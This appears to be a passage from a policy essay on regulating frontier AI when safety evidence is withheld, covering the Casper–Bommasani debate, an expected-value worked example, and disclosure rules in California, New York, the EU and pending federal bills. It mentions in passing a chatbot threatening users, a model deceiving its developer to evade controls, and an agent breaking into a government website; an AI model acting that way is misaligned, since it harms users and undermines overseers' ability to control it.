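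Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is valuable but argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some dangers also produce no evidence until they cause harm. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded, and that record encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings.

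They also describe a gap in the evidence that later disclosure could not fill. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an engineer's worried email can make the company lose a lawsuit. Unless the law requires records, some alarming evidence will never be written down.

Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits a food company. Process rules govern how developers go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues concede that limited understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Their 15 proposed goals include registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower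 protection. The public would get redacted versions of the documents that authorities receive in full.

The two sides therefore agree on more than their slogans suggest. Bommasani and co-authors also called for a registry, testing and incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gave regulators no particular role in these. Both sides accept that a ban needs more evidence than a duty to report. They still disagree about how much governments should do while waiting for more evidence, and process rules may burden companies more than Casper and colleagues believe. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do much of what the rules would require, but the burden would be greater for a company that has made no such promise.

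Parts of their argument are weaker. They compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and report that five of the Bommasani article's 17 authors had industry ties it didn't disclose. That is a reason to read the article warily, but people who demand evidence in bad faith can still be right that it is missing. The biases they list would also mostly lead people to overlook dangers, and they leave out unpublished null results, which have the opposite effect. This omission does little harm to their proposal, because a duty to report every risk assessment would cover the reassuring ones too, so people who think AI risk is exaggerated should want it as much as anyone.

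### Evidence that is slow and evidence that is hidden

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert review that the state legislature later cited, had already adopted the idea from an earlier edition of the safety report.

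Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to two causes, and waiting helps with only one of them. The science is immature, so nobody can yet reliably tell from tests what a model will do in the world. That should change as researchers finish trials and improve their methods. But developers also know things that outsiders don't, including how their models performed on internal tests, and some have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. A company can keep this information private for as long as it likes. A lawmaker who decides to wait should therefore ask whether the missing evidence doesn't exist yet or a company has it and hasn't published it.

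*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by researchers from many countries, addresses the second cause by urging policymakers to set up reporting by leading developers that would generate evidence. Advocacy groups have asked for more. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models could do, and they asked for compulsory independent audits and binding government safety standards. Whether missing evidence can justify a costly substantive rule, such as a binding safety standard, depends on the numbers.

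### A vote that turns on the missing results

Suppose a rule would cost 1, in billions of dollars, say, and would prevent a loss of 20 that may or may not be coming. The published evidence puts the chance of that loss at 3 percent. The rule would then prevent an expected loss of

0.03 × 20 = 0.6

which is less than it costs, so lawmakers who go by the published evidence should reject it. The rule breaks even when the chance of the loss is 1/20, or 5 percent, and is worth passing above that.

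Raising a reader's estimate of the probability of danger from 3 percent to 5 percent means multiplying the odds by about 1.7. The absence of results therefore justifies the rule if it is at least 1.7 times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't. In the earlier examples of silent developers, this ratio was 4.5 for one that published most of its safe results and only about 1.1 for one that published few of them.

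| How much likelier the silence is if the danger is real | Corrected risk | Expected loss prevented | Worth a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely (the missing results are mostly dull) | 1.5% | 0.3 | No |
| Equally likely | 3% | 0.6 | No |
| 1.5 times | 4.4% | 0.9 | No |
| 4.5 times | 12% | 2.4 | Yes |

Two lawmakers could agree about every published study, the cost of the rule and the size of the loss, and still vote differently because they disagree about what developers leave out. Correcting for unpublished null results can also turn a vote against a rule. A rule that cost 0.5 would pass at 3 percent but fail at 1.5 percent, so a lawmaker who forgot the correction might vote for it by mistake.

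The correction matters only when the estimate is near the break-even point. The rule would pass in every row of the table if the loss were 1,000 and fail in every row if it were 5. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from highly advanced AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate against. A lawmaker still has to vote, and voting against this rule amounts to betting that the risk is below 5 percent.

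The same numbers can be used to estimate what a reporting duty might be worth. Suppose the 3 percent is an average over two possibilities. There is a 10 percent chance that companies hold results that would put the risk at 21 percent, and a 90 percent chance that they hold no such results and the risk is 1 percent. Lawmakers who can't see what the companies hold will reject the rule. If they can see it, there is a 10 percent chance that they will find the alarming results and pass the rule, spending 1 to prevent an expected loss of 4.2. That is a gain of 3.2, which is worth 0.32 after multiplying by the 10 percent chance. Lawmakers should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.32 for a reporting duty, even though they should reject the rule itself on present evidence.

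This supports adopting process rules first, but within limits. If nothing in the companies' files could raise the estimated risk above 5 percent, lawmakers would reject the rule whatever they saw, and the reporting duty would be worth nothing for this decision. It would also be worth less if the results arrived after the harm.

### "We have seen worse but cannot show you"

Once lawmakers accept that hidden results can justify a law, some people will claim to have hidden results when they don't. How much such a claim should count depends on how likely people without hidden results are to make it too. Suppose that 90 percent of organisations with alarming evidence would say they have it, and 30 percent of those without any would say the same. The claim then triples the odds of danger, which raises the risk from 3 percent to 8.5 percent, and the rule passes. If 70 percent of the organisations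 without evidence would make the claim, the risk rises only to 3.8 percent, and the rule fails. Each law that passes because of secret evidence gives more people a reason to claim they have some, which makes later claims less informative.

The claim may also benefit whoever makes it. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) gives a cynical explanation of why some AI companies stress the dangers of their own products. If regulators believe that only the companies understand the problem, they may rely on the companies for guidance and so give the industry influence over its own oversight.

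In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the main bill then before Congress and wrote that it read like business interests winning out over safety concerns. A company that exaggerated the danger to burden its rivals would presumably have drafted something stricter. This draft might well have come from a company that wanted a say in its own regulation, but it might also have come from one that sincerely thought the stricter bill was a mistake.

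The argument over secret evidence has been sharpest in the debate about open models, which anyone can download and modify. Some biosecurity researchers wanted the law to discourage developers from releasing powerful open models, because users can remove the safeguards and a terrorist might then get help with a biological weapon. Part of their evidence was too hazardous to publish. One critic replied that asking for laws on the basis of secret information is extraordinary in a democracy. The critic said an organisation that does this should set out all the reasoning it can, say what evidence would show it was wrong, and pay trusted opponents to examine its case. Another, more hostile critic cited Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction and argued that if people in power want secret information to justify a policy, it will appear.

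A defender of the researchers answered that security law often works this way. Laws on spying and nuclear secrets depend partly on what intelligence agencies know, and officials with security clearance can inspect that evidence on the public's behalf. The defender also thought that only the claim that models without safeguards would soon be dangerous relied on hazardous information. Anyone could dispute the rest of the argument, including the claims that safeguards are easy to remove and that making developers liable for misuse would encourage better safeguards.

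The second reply is more useful because it reduces what people have to take on trust. Inspection by cleared officials is a weaker protection than it sounds. The intelligence on Iraq was wrong even though many officials had read it. Few legislators could judge a virology protocol, so in practice they would rely on government scientists, who would need the skill to find a flaw and a reason to look for one. Inspection should work better for a score on a fixed test than for a judgment about what terrorists might do. Lawmakers could also make a law based on secret evidence expire after a few years unless someone had published enough evidence to support it by then.

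### What California lets companies redact

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law exactly a year after Newsom's veto. Most of its duties are process rules for models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the heaviest apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of the risk assessments they carried out under the framework, along with the results.

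A company may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then do two things:

- describe the character of the redaction and justify it in the published version, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction"
- keep the unredacted information for five years.

The first duty at least lets readers know that something is missing, but the qualification allows the company to be vaguest about the most dangerous secrets. The law doesn't require the company to send the state the unredacted version, so normally nobody outside the company checks whether a redaction was justified.

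Companies also can't be sure which justifications will suffice or how much they may remove, particularly when a document contains another firm's secrets, as Andrea Martinez notes in a law-review post. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that nobody can tell whether software code qualifies as a trade secret without examining it, and examining it could destroy the secrecy. Most companies therefore simply assert that it qualifies. A company could make the same claim about a test result, and a reader who saw only the words "trade secret" would not know whether the result was alarming.

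The five years for which the California law requires companies to keep evidence may be too short, since differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about 16. A company could obey the law and still destroy the evidence before anyone is free to publish it.

The law discourages some forms of selective reporting. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they do so in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who work on the most serious risks from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general or federal authorities. Developers must explain whether and how they assess risk, but the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill notes that it sets no particular standards for these disclosures, so developers can comply even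 if their assessments are poor.

### New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's redaction clause almost word for word, including its five-year period. Developers get 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

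An earlier version would have done much more about withheld results. It would have required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to state officials and hire an independent auditor every year, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Developers would also have had to publish a summary of each audit. The final act has no audits and no protection for whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Instead, it lets a new state office add reporting or publication requirements by regulation, without another vote, as the law firm Wiley points out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That power could matter more than the audits and whistleblower protection would have.

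The European Union's Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with its AI Act, is designed mainly to inform regulators. Companies that sign it must document their models for the authorities, but are only encouraged to consider whether some of this information could also be made public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, attributes this to the limits of the AI Act. Signatories scored 11.2 points higher on average than other companies. But the code came out partway through the scoring and penalties were not yet in force, so the index suggests it had made little difference so far. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

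### The bills before Congress

Three federal proposals were pending in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. As introduced in July, it would require model reports, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would require AI companies to let government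 evaluators work inside them, as Anthropic now lets METR do by agreement.

The SAFE AI Act would probably do the most to correct the government's own view of the evidence, because evaluators inside a company could see results that never reach a report. Independent audits under the FRONTIER Act might do more to inform everyone else if auditors had to publish their conclusions. Meanwhile, the White House has acted without Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

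### Who gets to see the corrected record

| Duty | Where | Who learns the result | Effect on the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise risk assessments when releasing a model | California, New York | Everyone | Fills part of the gap |
| Describe and justify redactions | California, New York | Everyone | Shows that something is missing |
| Keep redacted material for five years | California, New York | Nobody, unless an investigation obtains it | None for now |
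| Report critical safety incidents | California, New York | State officials, with yearly totals for the legislature and governor | Adds a rough count if the totals are public |
| Summarise risks from models used internally | California, New York | State officials | None |
| Document models for regulators | EU code | Regulators | None, unless the company chooses to publish |
| Get approval before release | MONITOR Act (proposed) | The regulator | Indirect, through its decisions |
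| Admit government evaluators | SAFE AI Act (proposed) | The government | None by itself |

The duty to publish summaries helps the public most. Read literally, it covers every catastrophic risk assessment that a large developer carries out under its framework, so it should make reassuring results public along with alarming ones. The summaries would come close to a complete list of tests, but the developer writes the framework and can leave a test out of it.

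Both state laws also have a larger gap, because the duty to publish begins only when a developer releases a model to outsiders. If a company keeps a model for its own use because of alarming test results, it doesn't have to publish a report on that model. Instead, it sends the state a confidential summary, which is exempt from public-records requests. Test results can therefore determine whether a report is published, even if nothing is redacted. The gap would grow if companies kept more of their strongest models internal, as some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly favour.

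Incident reports also omit a lot. Under both laws, an incident is critical only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Deception that a test was designed to provoke doesn't count. An agent that broke into a government website without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer apparently wouldn't qualify. The first yearly totals are due in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, and a low total could be the result of few incidents or a narrow definition.

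Evidence that reaches the government may reach only one office. California's law lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, but it doesn't mention the summaries of internal risks. New York's office is allowed but not required to share those summaries with other government bodies. Legislators voting on the next AI bill could therefore have little more information than the public.

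Outsiders could learn something from a regulator's decisions. If the Commerce Department approved 20 models and blocked two, the public would know that officials who had seen the evidence thought those two were too dangerous to release. People would still have to trust the department's judgment, and they wouldn't know how close the other 20 had come to being blocked.

New York's office might be able to fill part of the gap under its existing powers. It could require each large developer to publish how many catastrophic-risk assessments it ran in the past year, including those on models it never released, and how many results it redacted for public safety. Readers could use these yearly totals, which would combine all kinds of risk, to put an upper limit on the number of alarming results they hadn't seen.
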